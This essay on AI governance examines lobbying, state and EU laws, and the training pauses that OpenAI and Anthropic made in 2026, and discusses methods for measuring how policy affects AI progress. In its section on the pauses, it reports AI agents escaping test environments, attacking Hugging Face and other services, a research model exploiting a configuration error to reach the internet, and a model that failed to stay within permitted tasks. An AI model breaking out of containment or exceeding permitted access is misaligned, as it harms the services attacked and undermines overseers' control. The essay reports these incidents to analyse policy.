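California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed one AI safety bill in 2024 and signed a weaker one a year later. The first, SB 1047, covered models that cost over $100 million to train. Developers would have had to publish safety plans and be able to shut a model down, and the state could have sued them if a violation led to serious harm. OpenAI, Google, Meta and many investors opposed the bill. Newsom objected that it regulated models by their size and cost and ignored how people used them. The second bill, SB 53, kept the published safety plans but dropped the shutdown requirement and most of the legal liability.

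Nothing about the technology ruled out the stricter law. The law also would not have put California's companies at an obvious disadvantage, because it was meant to cover developers who did business in the state wherever they were based. Newsom may sincerely have thought it was a bad law, as some independent researchers did, but that would also be a political judgement, and another governor might have signed it.

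In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to reject the House's proposed moratorium on state AI laws. In December President Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. The technology and the rivalry with China were the same both times, so competition evidently did not determine whether federal officials would let states regulate AI.

Industry spends heavily to influence these choices. In August 2025 investors at Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation. Anthropic later gave $20 million to a group on the other side. Chatham House reports that the digital industry's spending on lobbying in Brussels rose by more than half in four years, to $175 million in 2025. That covers every digital law, but is only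 about 0.03 per cent of the $527 billion that the biggest data-centre companies were expected to invest in 2026.

Companies and investors would have little reason to spend $100 million fighting laws they expected to change nothing, so the spending is evidence that laws can have influence. But they may only be worried about paperwork, and a law can cost a company a lot without making anyone safer.

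It is harder to show that the money works, because lobbyists and donors often support politicians who already agree with them. In November 2026 Democrats won both houses of Congress, and voter surveys that Uuk mentions suggest that worries about AI and data centres helped them. Leading the Future supports candidates from both parties, so the result wasn't simply a defeat for it, but the money evidently hadn't ended voters' worries.

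Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*. Fifteen of them said that industry influences regulation by setting the agenda, 13 mentioned direct advocacy, ten mentioned influence over academic research, and nine mentioned control of information. The growing share of industry witnesses in Congress fits the answer about agenda-setting well. The interviews record what a small group of experts on one country's policy believed, and can't show how different the laws would have been if companies had stayed silent. Companies also know things that lawmakers need to hear.

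How many people a regulator can hire is also a political choice, since a government that can afford to subsidise data centres can afford to staff a regulator adequately. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the campaign group Pour Demain, which found the Office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

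Some of the weakness does come from the technology. Nobody yet knows how to look inside a model and reliably predict what it will do, so even a well-funded regulator would struggle to check a developer's safety claims. OpenAI can't tell the Commission what its agents are doing if it doesn't know. More money might speed up research into how these systems work, but a government can't get that understanding just by deciding to.

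### Whether governments chose differently

AI companions are the clearest case of governments choosing different rules for the same technology. China forbids designs that encourage emotional dependence in anyone. California and New York require chatbots to disclose that they aren't human and to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts. The Federal Trade Commission asked seven companies about their companion chatbots in September 2025, but Just Security found that nearly a year later the inquiry had produced no rule, settlement or enforcement action. The chatbots work much the same way in all these places, so the differences in rules must come mostly from politics and law.

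But no country gains a military or economic lead from how chatbots affect their users' loneliness or happiness, so even on Dafoe's theory, culture and politics can decide such matters. Frontier development is the harder test, and governments have acted much more alike there. The laws in Europe, California and New York require developers to document, test and report. None limits how capable a model may be, and compute thresholds only determine which developers must comply.

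This pattern fits the competition view better than the political-choice view. Lobbying could also explain it, because companies everywhere oppose limits on development more strongly than they oppose labels and warnings. In Europe, competition and lobbying are difficult to separate because the fear of falling behind was partly real and was also the lobbyists' best argument. France and Germany persuaded the EU to weaken the AI Act's requirements for general-purpose models, and Chatham House notes that they cited competitiveness. The French company Mistral, which hoped to compete with American companies, argued for lighter rules.

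Relations between governments can also affect whether AI laws are enforced. The EU could in principle keep a dangerous model out of its market, but Trump has accused it of using its technology laws to target American companies, and Bloomberg expects formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic to raise tensions further. If the Commission holds back for fear of American retaliation, trade rivalry will have weakened the law, rather than a belief that Europe must race to build AI.

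Chatham House doubts that the United States and China will accept binding limits under present conditions. American leaders see no reason to constrain their own industry through a treaty when they could regulate it at home, and China won't let foreigners inspect its models and training methods. Chatham House thinks lasting rules may come only after a crisis, once politicians have more to lose from doing nothing than from cooperating. The attack on Hugging Face was evidently not a large enough crisis to produce such rules. Five months later, several American states were investigating and the European Commission was still assessing the companies' replies.

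## What do the pauses of 2026 show about the room to slow down?

The attack on Hugging Face led to no binding rules, but it led OpenAI to pause some of its training. In November, Anthropic put off training its next model. An earlier campaign for a pause had failed. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, but no leading developer stopped. Elon Musk signed the letter and launched his own AI company, xAI, within four months.

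Three months before the letter, Katja Grace (2022) had argued in *Let's think about slowing down AI* that people worried about AI were too quick to dismiss slowing it down. Grace, who works at AI Impacts, thought restraint in technology was fairly ordinary. For example, American regulators barred human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection was killing about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Commercial pressure can also be weaker than it looks. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial illnesses were killing about 300,000 Americans a year.

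Grace suspected that people in this debate treat any commercial pressure as unlimited and any temporary delay as worthless. The usual objection to a slowdown, which she took from the blogger Scott Alexander, is that it would mostly hold back the United States and the most careful companies, so reckless ones would build advanced AI first. She replied that people can coordinate without a world treaty. Researchers can agree on precautions, funders can move money to safer work, and chip makers can choose whom to sell to. She concluded only that some kind of slowdown was probably worth trying.

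Company policy then seemed to move the other way. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, had committed the company to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped that pledge, so it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. This is close to the competition view, because it makes restraint an option only for the leader.

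### What OpenAI and Anthropic stopped

According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face in July also broke into four other services. In response, OpenAI halted frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or reach the internet through tools. It then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives a second reason for the slowdown. Early tests suggested that the company's next model, GPT-6 Astra, might be good enough at hacking to reach the "Critical" level in OpenAI's safety policy.

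Anthropic's models had also escaped from tests. On 31 August the company announced that it had halted outside evaluations of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

OpenAI began releasing Astra to selected customers on 3 September. Concern about hacking led OpenAI to make the public version refuse advanced hacking requests and to plan to let only a small group of testers use the model's full abilities. This concern may also have delayed the release, but not by long.

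In September a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. On 20 September OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and running them with tools. It also set teams of AI agents to look for other ways out, and The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that they found several, including previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI repaired these and resumed training on 1 October. By then it had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its permitted tasks in internal tests. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* adds that OpenAI now trains its frontier models without internet access.

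The longest pause came last. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company wanted better protection against theft of its models and stronger evidence that they would behave as intended. Smaller research projects continued, and he expected them to make up for some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). He also said that Anthropic would extend the delay if its security wasn't good enough by January.

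| Pause | What stopped | Length | Stated reason | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, announced in August | Reinforcement learning for models due for release | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | The July attack and Astra's hacking ability | Delays to frontier research, more computing power spent on monitoring |
| OpenAI, September | Training and tool use for its most capable models | 11 days | A model reached the internet | Lost training time, security repairs |
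| Anthropic, announced in November | Pretraining of its next frontier model | At least six weeks | A higher safety standard, with no incident | A later model, more than 100 staff moved to safety work |

### What the pauses cost and whether rivals gained

OpenAI said that its stricter security had caused "great cost and delays" but gave no total. It did say that the AI systems that now monitor its models for signs of unauthorised behaviour use about 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity they monitor. With a fixed number of chips, OpenAI could do only 83 per cent (1/1.2) as much of that activity as before, which over a year is like losing two months of it. The permanent safeguards may therefore slow OpenAI more than the two-week pause did, although they apply only to some of its computing.

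Some rivals released better models during the pauses. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days after OpenAI's second pause began, and by the end of the month the model led a ranking by the testing company Artificial Analysis. But Anthropic must have trained most or all of Opus 5.5 before OpenAI stopped, so the pause can't explain the model's lead. In early December, nobody could yet tell whether Anthropic's own delay would help a competitor, because a model that starts pretraining in November isn't ready for months.

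Amodei considers six weeks a substantial delay, because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart, while Chinese models are generally six to 12 months behind American ones. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead over an American rival, but only 12 to 23 per cent of the lead over China. An American company that delays this long therefore has more to fear from American rivals than from Chinese ones. Competition among American companies is the easier problem to solve, because Congress could make them all wait at the same time.

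Withholding a finished model may have set Anthropic back more than any of these pauses did. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post from Tech Trenches, quotes Amodei's claim that Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from February to June and probably lost much of a several-month lead.

The blogger mainly complains that nobody outside Anthropic can check the November delay. No outsider saw the original schedule, and Anthropic will decide for itself when its safeguards are good enough. Anthropic had also already disclosed the delay as a business risk in the prospectus it filed in October before selling shares to the public. This disclosure makes the delay more believable, because a false statement in a prospectus can have legal consequences. The blogger accepts that Anthropic probably did delay something, but points out that it released new versions of two other models on 9 November.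 The delay has not reduced what the company can sell this year.

Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the situation in August to a yellow flag in a motor race, when every driver must slow down and nobody may overtake. He noted that AI companies had made no formal agreement of this kind. Racing drivers obey the flag partly because officials punish those who don't, and no official had that role in AI.

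### Why the companies paused

OpenAI paused mostly because of a technical failure. Agents had escaped from its test environments, so running more agents there risked another attack. It resumed work after repairing the environments. Most companies in that position would probably have stopped for a while, whatever their safety policy required.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which ties safeguards to how dangerous a model's abilities are, still made some difference. On 7 August, when OpenAI decided that Astra might have reached the Critical level for hacking, it extended its monitoring from training and evaluation to everything Astra did with tools. But by 18 August OpenAI was rewriting the framework, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports. The new version may well be stricter, but Anthropic's revision in February shows that a company can also loosen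 its rules when they become inconvenient.

Anthropic's delay is harder to explain, because Amodei said no safety incident caused it. The revised policy may not have required it either, since Anthropic's lead over American rivals was at most a few months. Staff pressure is one possible cause. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprinted Axios column, cites reporting that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic think their companies can no longer safely release their most powerful internal models, and that some want to stop training new ones. An Anthropic researcher had resigned in September with a public warning about the danger to humanity.

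Reputation is another possible cause. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes a "Race to the Top". When candidates accept a job at Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then often take an interest in it. If he is right, competition for staff can make companies more careful. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic's own effort to build superintelligence first also pushes its rivals to move faster. Both effects could be real, but neither writer measures them.

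A reputation for safety may also please investors. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 per cent on the morning it announced the delay, 11 days after it raised $81.3 billion in the largest stock-market listing ever. But index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise may have had little to do with the delay.

Fear of lawsuits and regulation probably played a part too. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and any of them might sue or complain to a regulator. Outsiders can't tell how much this fear mattered, because all of these pressures favoured a pause during the same few months.

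Competition can also weaken the people inside a company who would ask for a pause. Frimpong (2026), in *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, studied this at Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft. He read company policies, public statements, journalism and academic work, and sorted the evidence under five headings:

- what ethics structures the company had
- whether they could influence decisions
- how much competitive pressure the company faced
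- whether staff could raise concerns and have them acted on
- whether ethical oversight kept its influence in the end.

All four companies had formal ethics structures, but these were often only advisory. Competition shortened deadlines, which left less time for ethical review. Frimpong calls the result "ethics suppression", meaning that oversight formally continues but has little effect on decisions. He doesn't think it is inevitable.

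The study suggests how this could happen, but it can't show how often it does. Frimpong worked alone from public sources, without interviews or internal records. He chose companies that already faced strong competition and a public dispute over ethics or governance, so he would have found the two together even if they were unrelated. He treated Microsoft as an example of the risk, though the evidence of conflict there was thin. He submitted the paper in June 2026, before OpenAI's pauses, and did not include Anthropic.

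### Promises to go slower

On 12 September Amodei published the first part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, whose title echoes "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter by AI employees from July. He proposed that companies give independent evaluators working inside them the same sort of access employees have, that democratic governments and industry jointly control the pace of AI, and that the United States seek an understanding with China. Within nine hours the four biggest labs had endorsed a slower pace, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

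In the race game, public promises like these might make each company think its rivals are more likely to hold back. But a promise that nobody can check shouldn't raise that estimate by much. The evaluators could raise it more, because they would see whether a company was keeping its promise. Anthropic has begun working with some evaluators, and OpenAI promised to do the same.

Governments responded with talks and voluntary commitments. On 25 September the United States announced that it and China would set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and hold a dialogue on advanced AI. Four days later Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, outside auditors and a board committee but can't be enforced in court. Ya Libnan reports that by the end of November there were still no new laws and no real enforcement.

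*AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists competition at home and abroad, the pursuit of profit and opposition from President Trump as obstacles to a slowdown. The White House doesn't want to lose its lead over China. But OpenAI postponed its stock-market listing while it worked on safety, which removed one source of pressure to grow quickly.

On 30 November several companies asked for rules again. OpenAI's leaders proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. Companies would prove their safeguards before passing each limit. Amodei outlined a law that would require risk assessments, outside audits and evaluators inside companies. It would also make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to develop the next one. Anthropic has started with its own 14-day wait.

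Suppose a company finishes a new model every 120 days, and each model lets it do research 20 per cent faster than the last. If it uses the new model at once, it does as much research in 120 days as the old model would have allowed in 144. Waiting 14 days before using it would reduce that to about 141 days' worth, a loss of 2 per cent, while waiting 90 days would reduce it to 126, a loss of 12.5 per cent. If each model doubled the speed of research, a company that waited 90 days would lose 37.5 per cent of the research. The rule would therefore slow companies most when AI was speeding up its own development fastest.

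Enforcing it would be difficult. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic's wait doesn't apply to safety work and that Anthropic decides which research qualifies. Better ways of finding errors in a model's reasoning, for example, might make the model both safer and more capable.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". He means that only big companies can afford to comply with such rules. A $10 million audit would take 0.1 per cent of the revenue of a company that earns $10 billion a year, and all the revenue of one that earns $10 million. Lawmakers could exempt small developers, as existing laws do with compute thresholds. But safety campaigners also worry about smaller models that anyone can download and modify, and with an exemption the rules wouldn't cover those.

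### How much the pauses count against determinism

The pauses were short and partial. OpenAI's two pauses, of two weeks and 11 days, totalled 25 days, or about 7 per cent of a year, and it continued some of its research and its work on products during the first. Each company decided for itself when to stop and when to start again. Amodei still thinks that halting AI development altogether would be "both infeasible and undesirable". The pauses are consistent with the view of Barnett and colleagues, who have always accepted that people can delay a technology.

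The pauses are better evidence against a strong version of the competition view, in which no company in a close race can risk stopping. OpenAI stopped twice, but its agents were putting the company itself at risk, so stopping may simply have been in its interest. This matches Grace's point that no economic force pushes people to build a machine they expect to harm them. Anthropic's delay is stronger evidence of voluntary restraint because no accident forced it, but it is the hardest to verify.

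A public body might have been able to impose these pauses, because an American government order had already led Anthropic to take two frontier models offline that summer. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including its own employees, as Miami Herald's *The White House asks Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 days after release* reports. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone within hours. It said the government was worried about a way to get round the safeguards on Fable 5's hacking abilities. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, describes the order as the first known use of export-control powers of this kind.

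The department lifted the order on 30 June, after 18 days, longer than OpenAI's pauses of two weeks in August and 11 days in September. The order was meant to restrict access to the models, not to stop Anthropic from training new ones. It may also have slowed Anthropic's research, since foreign staff could no longer use the company's best models. But nobody has tested whether the same powers would let a government stop a training run.

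The federal government also had a framework for reviewing frontier models, which supported an executive order of 2 June. The framework was voluntary, and in September Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) was still asking the White House to publish it. Officials acted within days of Fable 5's release when they thought foreigners might misuse it, but offered a voluntary accord when the companies asked for limits on development. This contrast suggests that political choice explains part of the government's weakness. Fear of losing to China may have influenced that choice, though by Amodei's figures a six-week delay would have used less than a quarter of the American lead.

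## What evidence would tell these views apart?

The pauses of 2026 fit almost every view in this debate, partly because nobody had said beforehand what a pause should do. An observation helps decide between two views only if it is more probable under one than the other. If a result has a 95 per cent chance under one view and a 92 per cent chance under another, seeing it multiplies the odds in favour of the first by only 0.95/0.92, or about 1.03. If the chances were 95 and 20 per cent, the odds would rise nearly fivefold.

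### What each view predicts

The table sets out what people who hold each view should expect. A dagger marks a prediction that at least one other view shares.

| View | Frontier progress after a binding restriction | Similar countries with different rules | Rivals, after one developer or country pauses | Effects over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-course | Slows at most, then resumes on the same path | Differ in timing and use†, but end up with the same technologies | Fill the gap† | Fade† |
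| Competition | Barely changes if the rule covers one country, slows if it covers all the rivals | Differ in use†, but act alike where AI gives a lead over rivals | Fill the gap† | Fade if rivals stay free†, last under an agreement they can verify |
| Steering | Barely slows, but models have different safeguards | Differ in safeguards and use† | Fill the gap in capability†, and may copy the safeguards | Last, once products and habits have settled |
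| Lever | Slows if the restriction cuts compute, barely changes otherwise | Differ in capability, depending on access to chips | Fill the gap only if they have spare chips | Last as long as the chokepoint does |
| Political-choice | Slows if the rule is strict and officials enforce it | Differ in use† and even in frontier rules, depending on who governs | Fill the gap only if their governments let them | Last until the politics change |

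Differences in how countries use AI do little to tell these views apart, because almost everyone expects them. Jedlička expects AI to spread at different speeds under different regimes, and Barnett and colleagues also accept that governments can regulate use. Jedlička makes the stronger claim that a trend may branch or reverse as people react to it. A lasting reversal at the frontier would be hard to reconcile with the view that technology follows a fixed course.

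An agreement that covered all the rivals, and that they could verify, would distinguish the fixed-course view from the competition view. People who hold the competition view should expect it to last, while Barnett and colleagues should expect only a delay. A fair test would need a set period, such as counting the agreement as lasting if no one trained a model above the agreed limit for 15 years.

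We can test the competition view against the political-choice view only if the government changes while the rivalry with China stays the same. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027. If Congress then limited frontier development without any concession from China, that would support the political-choice view. A failure to limit it would be weaker evidence for the competition view, because President Trump could veto the bill.

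The lever and political-choice views imply different effects for two equally strict rules, one on chips and one on something without a chokepoint, such as the publication of new algorithms. On the lever view, only the chip rule should have much effect.

### When rivals have filled a gap

OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models*, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, Google released three Gemini 4 models between 10 and 18 November, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Fable 5.2 overtook one of the new Gemini models to lead the Artificial Analysis ranking.

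This looks like rivals filling a gap, but the lead often changes hands anyway. In Epoch AI's list of record-setting models, the leading company changed five times in the 635 days between 12 September 2024 and 9 June 2026. If changes come at random at that rate, the chance of at least one in any six weeks is

1 − e^(−5 × 42/635) = 28%.

If the leading AI company changed during Anthropic's six-week delay, that would be weak evidence that the delay caused the change. Stronger evidence would be a rival bringing a release forward or buying chips that the pausing company had given up.

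The answer can also depend on when researchers look. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that the best open-weight model, meaning one that anyone can download, did about as well on cybersecurity as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. A rule that kept some hacking ability out of closed models only might therefore seem to work in a study done after three months and to fail in one done after a year.

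### Four ways to estimate an effect

An interrupted time series compares what happened after a change with a projection of the earlier trend. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* uses a similar approach to look for a change of pace in its Capabilities Index. The best score rose by 8.3 points a year until about April 2024 and by 15.5 points a year after that.

But the 90 per cent interval for the date of the change runs from March 2023 to August 2024. President Biden's executive order on AI and the start of the EU's AI Act both fall within it, so a careless analyst could conclude that regulation had nearly doubled the speed of AI progress. Epoch AI points instead to reasoning models and reinforcement learning, though the first reasoning models came out just after the interval ends. If researchers can't date a near-doubling to within a year, they will struggle to link a much smaller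 change to a particular law.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to each of four measures of AI capabilities and checked how well each curve predicted data left out of the fit. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. The same check would be useful for testing whether a policy changed a trend, because an analyst who tries enough curves can usually find one that bends at the date of the policy.

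Difference-in-differences compares the change in a place that adopted a rule with the change in a similar place that didn't. Suppose that after Illinois's ban on AI therapy, the share of adults using therapy apps fell from 6 to 3 per cent there, and from 6 to 5 per cent in a neighbouring state without a ban. Something other than the ban presumably lowered use by 1 percentage point in both states, so the ban's estimated effect is the remaining 2-point fall in Illinois. This estimate is right only if use would have changed by the same amount in both states without the ban.

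When no single place is similar enough, researchers can build a synthetic control, which is a weighted average of several places. To study Italy's four-week loss of ChatGPT in 2023, they might find that a mix of 50 per cent Spain, 30 per cent France and 20 per cent Greece had matched Italy's software output for the previous two years. The estimated effect would be the gap between Italy and the mix after the loss began. They would then repeat the comparison for each of the other countries, as if it had lost ChatGPT instead. If Italy's gap were the largest of 20, luck alone would produce that result about one time in 20.

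Process tracing follows one decision step by step through documents, dates and interviews. For example, it could examine a flaw that Britain's AI Security Institute reported to OpenAI and OpenAI then fixed. The institute probably made little difference if an internal schedule showed that engineers had already planned the fix, but it probably made a large one if they had judged the safeguard sound a week before the report. Process tracing doesn't need a second country for comparison, so it suits frontier AI, but companies choose which records to release.

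### What spoils these comparisons

There are very few cases to compare at the frontier. Every record-setting model that Epoch AI lists since March 2023 came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Research in general is also concentrated. Milner and Solstad point out that the seven largest industrialised countries did about 84 per cent of the world's research and development in 1995, and that most countries get most of their technology from abroad. Comparing countries is therefore a much better way to study how rules affect the use of AI than how they affect its invention. Even for use, a synthetic control with only five comparison countries can't give strong results, because the country with the rule would show the largest of the six gaps one time in six by chance if the rule had no effect.

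Effects also spill over between places. Suppose a Californian law leads developers to cut serious incidents by 30 per cent in California and, because they sell the same model everywhere, by 25 per cent in Texas. Comparing the two states would show an effect of only 5 percentage points. Spillovers can also make an effect look too large. If a state's moratorium sends ten data centres to a neighbouring state, the first state has ten fewer than it would have had and the neighbour has ten more, so the difference between them is 20, though the total hasn't changed.

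Companies often act before a rule takes effect. Tencent removed its custom AI characters weeks before China's rules on them began, so comparing its app just before and just after the start date would show no change. Buyers can also stockpile chips before an export ban, which makes the later fall in sales look larger than the fall in use. Jedlička gives the more general reason that people respond to what they expect a technology to do. His example is a bank run, in which false rumours of failure can cause a real one. Researchers can partly correct for this by measuring from when companies first learned of a rule.

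Officials may also pass a rule because progress is already fast. If they act while progress is speeding up, it may still be fast afterward, and the rule will seem useless even if it slowed progress. If they act after one unusually large jump, the next year will probably be slower anyway, and the rule will seem to have worked. OpenAI's August pause is hard to interpret for the same reason, since the company stopped partly because its next model looked unusually capable.

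Finally, other things change at the same time as policy. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the computing power of the TPU chips that Broadcom shipped doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026. If a modest restriction had taken effect that autumn, AI progress could have sped up and still been slower than it would have been without the restriction.

### How large an effect would show up

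Epoch AI's latest estimate is that the index grows by 14 points a year. At that rate, if every developer stopped completely for two weeks, the index would be about 0.5 points lower than it otherwise would have been (14 × 14/365). At the earlier estimate of 15.5 points a year, it would be about 0.6 points lower. A rule that slowed progress by a fifth would leave the index about 3 points lower after a year at either rate.

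A model's index score can move by more than half a point without any change in the model. In Epoch AI's data up to December 2025, Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0 and GPT-5.2 scored 152.0. In the September 2026 data, they scored 153.1 and 153.3, reversing their order. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* put Claude Fable 5.1 at 164, but Mantell and Stewart put it at 166 in October.

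Epoch AI periodically updates the results behind the index, according to its *Methodology*. In November it also changed the statistical model. Álvarez and Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, expect the new model to give better-justified estimates of uncertainty. Anyone measuring a policy's effect should take all the scores from one edition, or they may mistake a revision for an effect.

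Individual models also scatter around the trend. The trend for 3 December 2026 is 168.8, and Epoch AI's 90 per cent prediction interval for the next frontier model runs from 165.2 to 175.0. If nothing has changed, the next model has a 5 per cent chance of scoring below that interval. If the lower side of the scatter follows a bell curve, the 3.6 points between the trend and the lower limit imply a standard deviation of about 2.2. The next table uses that standard deviation to estimate how often a real slowdown would push the next model below the interval, if the whole loss showed up at once.

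| What happens to all developers | Points lost | Chance that the next model falls below the interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 5% |
| Two-week halt | 0.5 | 8% |
| Six-week halt | 1.6 | 18% |
| One year at four-fifths speed | 2.8 | 36% |
| One year at half speed | 7 | 94% |

As given at the start of this section, the next model has a 92 per cent chance of scoring within or above the interval after a two-week halt, compared with 95 per cent without one. These probabilities are so close that seeing such a score barely changes the odds between the views. The lack of a visible drop after a short pause is therefore not evidence that pausing is futile. Even a rule that lowered scores by 3 points over a year would usually go unnoticed in a single score. The effect would be easier to detect across several models, because some of the scatter averages out.

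Real pauses would be harder to detect than the table suggests. If OpenAI paused alone, Anthropic and Google could still set records. A pause in training affects scores only when the delayed model comes out, perhaps months later, and companies may catch up by then. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that measurement is also getting harder, based on METR's tests of public models.

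Researchers would do better to measure something closer to the policy, such as the date a training run began or the compute it used. Zvi, in *AI #196*, reports that OpenAI has called on other developers to publish how their pretraining has improved, as it did in November, and has proposed using this information to pace AI development. Such figures might show a halt in pretraining before test scores did, if companies measured their models on the same text and let outsiders check the results.

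### Tests from 2027 onwards

Several rules will soon provide new evidence. The table gives results that would count for particular views, stated before anyone knows what will happen.

| Test | Result | View it would support |
|---|---|---|
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Developers fix or hold back models because of the state's questions | Steering |
| | Officials find serious breaches but drop the cases after lobbying | Political-choice |
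| Licence deadline for renting chips to Chinese companies, 17 February 2027 | Chinese developers that depend on rented chips fall behind those that don't | Lever |
| | They keep pace by using other chips | Fixed-course or competition |
| First EU enforcement decisions, no date set | OpenAI or Anthropic changes how it tests its models everywhere | Steering |
| | The Commission allows a practice it thinks unsafe because rivals abroad allow it | Competition |
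| EU high-risk duties, from 2 December 2027 | Products gain human checks or records and keep them | Steering |
| | Lawmakers weaken the duties only where European firms face foreign rivals | Competition |
| | They weaken them just as much where there are no foreign rivals | Political-choice |
| Illinois audits, due from 2028 | Auditors find breaches that companies had not reported, and the companies correct them | Steering |
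| | Illinois weakens the audits after lobbying, though they put no local company at a disadvantage | Political-choice |

None of these rules caps capability, so continued progress at the frontier after New York's law takes effect will not be evidence of whether a cap would work. The chip rule comes closest to testing a cap, but it covers only China's access to compute.

Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* reports that New York gives companies 72 hours to disclose an incident, while California gives them 15 days. The same companies will report to both states, so researchers can check whether the earlier notice led officials to ask questions or companies to act sooner. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports that current guidance calls for large developers to submit quarterly summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. If the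 state publishes enough of these summaries, outsiders could use them to trace decisions made before a release. The new oversight office will also report annually, according to EIN Presswire's *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety*.

Counting catastrophes would be a poor way to judge the law. The law defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Suppose the chance of such an incident is 2 per cent a year and the law halves it. The chance of ten years without an incident would then be 90 per cent with the law and 82 per cent without it, so a decade without one would be weak evidence that the law worked.

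If companies file their reports and change nothing, that would be only modest evidence against the steering view, because a law with larger penalties might still work. This law covers large developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and its maximum penalty for a repeat violation is $3 million, at most 0.6 per cent of a covered developer's annual revenue.

The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that Illinois's law also starts in 2027, with similar duties plus independent audits. Because the audits come later, researchers can compare the companies' own reports from 2027 with what auditors find. If the auditors find nothing new, the companies may have been honest or the auditors may have been weak. Planting a few known faults in test records beforehand and counting how many the auditors catch would help show which.

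The EU's timetable allows a difference-in-differences study. For about eight months, the high-risk duties will cover systems such as hiring software but not yet AI built into regulated products, so researchers could compare changes in the two groups. But makers of regulated products may prepare early, which would make the duties' effect look smaller than it is. Similar hiring software in Britain could provide another comparison, unless its makers sell the same version in both places.

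Researchers could separate the effect of the rental rule from that of American developers' stronger defences against copying by comparing Chinese developers that rent most of their compute with those that own their chips. This works if the defences slow all of them about equally. If Moonshot, which relies on rented chips, had been improving at the same pace as developers with their own chips but then fell two months further behind than they did, the rental rule would be the likelier cause. If they all fell behind equally, the stronger defences would be the likelier cause. Researchers should repeat the comparison a year later, because buyers may find other chips and Washington may change the rule again.
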